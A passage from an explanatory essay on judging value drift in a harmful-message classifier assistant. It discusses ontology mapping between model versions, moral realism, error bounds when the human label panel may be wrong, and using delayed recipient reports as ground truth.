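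De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it applies only to finite-state models with the same sensors and motors. It takes too much computation for large models, and the search can settle on a poor map. It also compares states only by their behavior, so it can't distinguish two states that lead to the same observations, even if one is morally worse. For the message assistant, a linear map between its old and new encoders is much more practical. Either kind of map is useful when the past self is the reference, but neither can show whether the old standard was worth keeping.

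### Moral facts as the missing labels

Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts. If they are right, and those facts settle whether each message is harmful, then there is a fixed y. As long as the facts about the messages didn't change, exactly one version of the assistant is right about each of the 8 messages whose verdict changed. March's assistant and September's therefore made 8 mistakes between them on these messages, but either one could have made any number of those mistakes, from none to all 8.

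The drift detector can't use the moral facts, because its labels still come from people. Suppose the panel is wrong about k of the 100 messages. Since the assistant disagrees with the panel on 3, it is wrong about between |3 − k| and 3 + k messages. If k is 5, the assistant has made between 2 and 8 mistakes. The developers can't determine k, because they would need to know the moral facts to do so.

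Realism does affect how they should interpret the result of reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral facts could stay the same while people's reflective equilibria drift, and advocates of the method claim that it can make moral beliefs better justified, not that it gives direct access to moral truth. For a realist, then, the 2 rejected changes are an estimate of the assistant's errors among the 8, and the estimate may be wrong. March's labels and snapshot are therefore worth keeping even after a careful review, because a later review might find that March's assistant was right.

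People can check some of the facts relevant to harm. Recipients can report whether a message distressed them, and later events may show that a threat was serious. Such labels arrive late and cover only some messages, but they give stream-learning methods a y that depends less on the panel's opinion. Developers can use them to check whether the assistant still predicts distress or violence accurately, but not to decide how much distress makes a message harmful.
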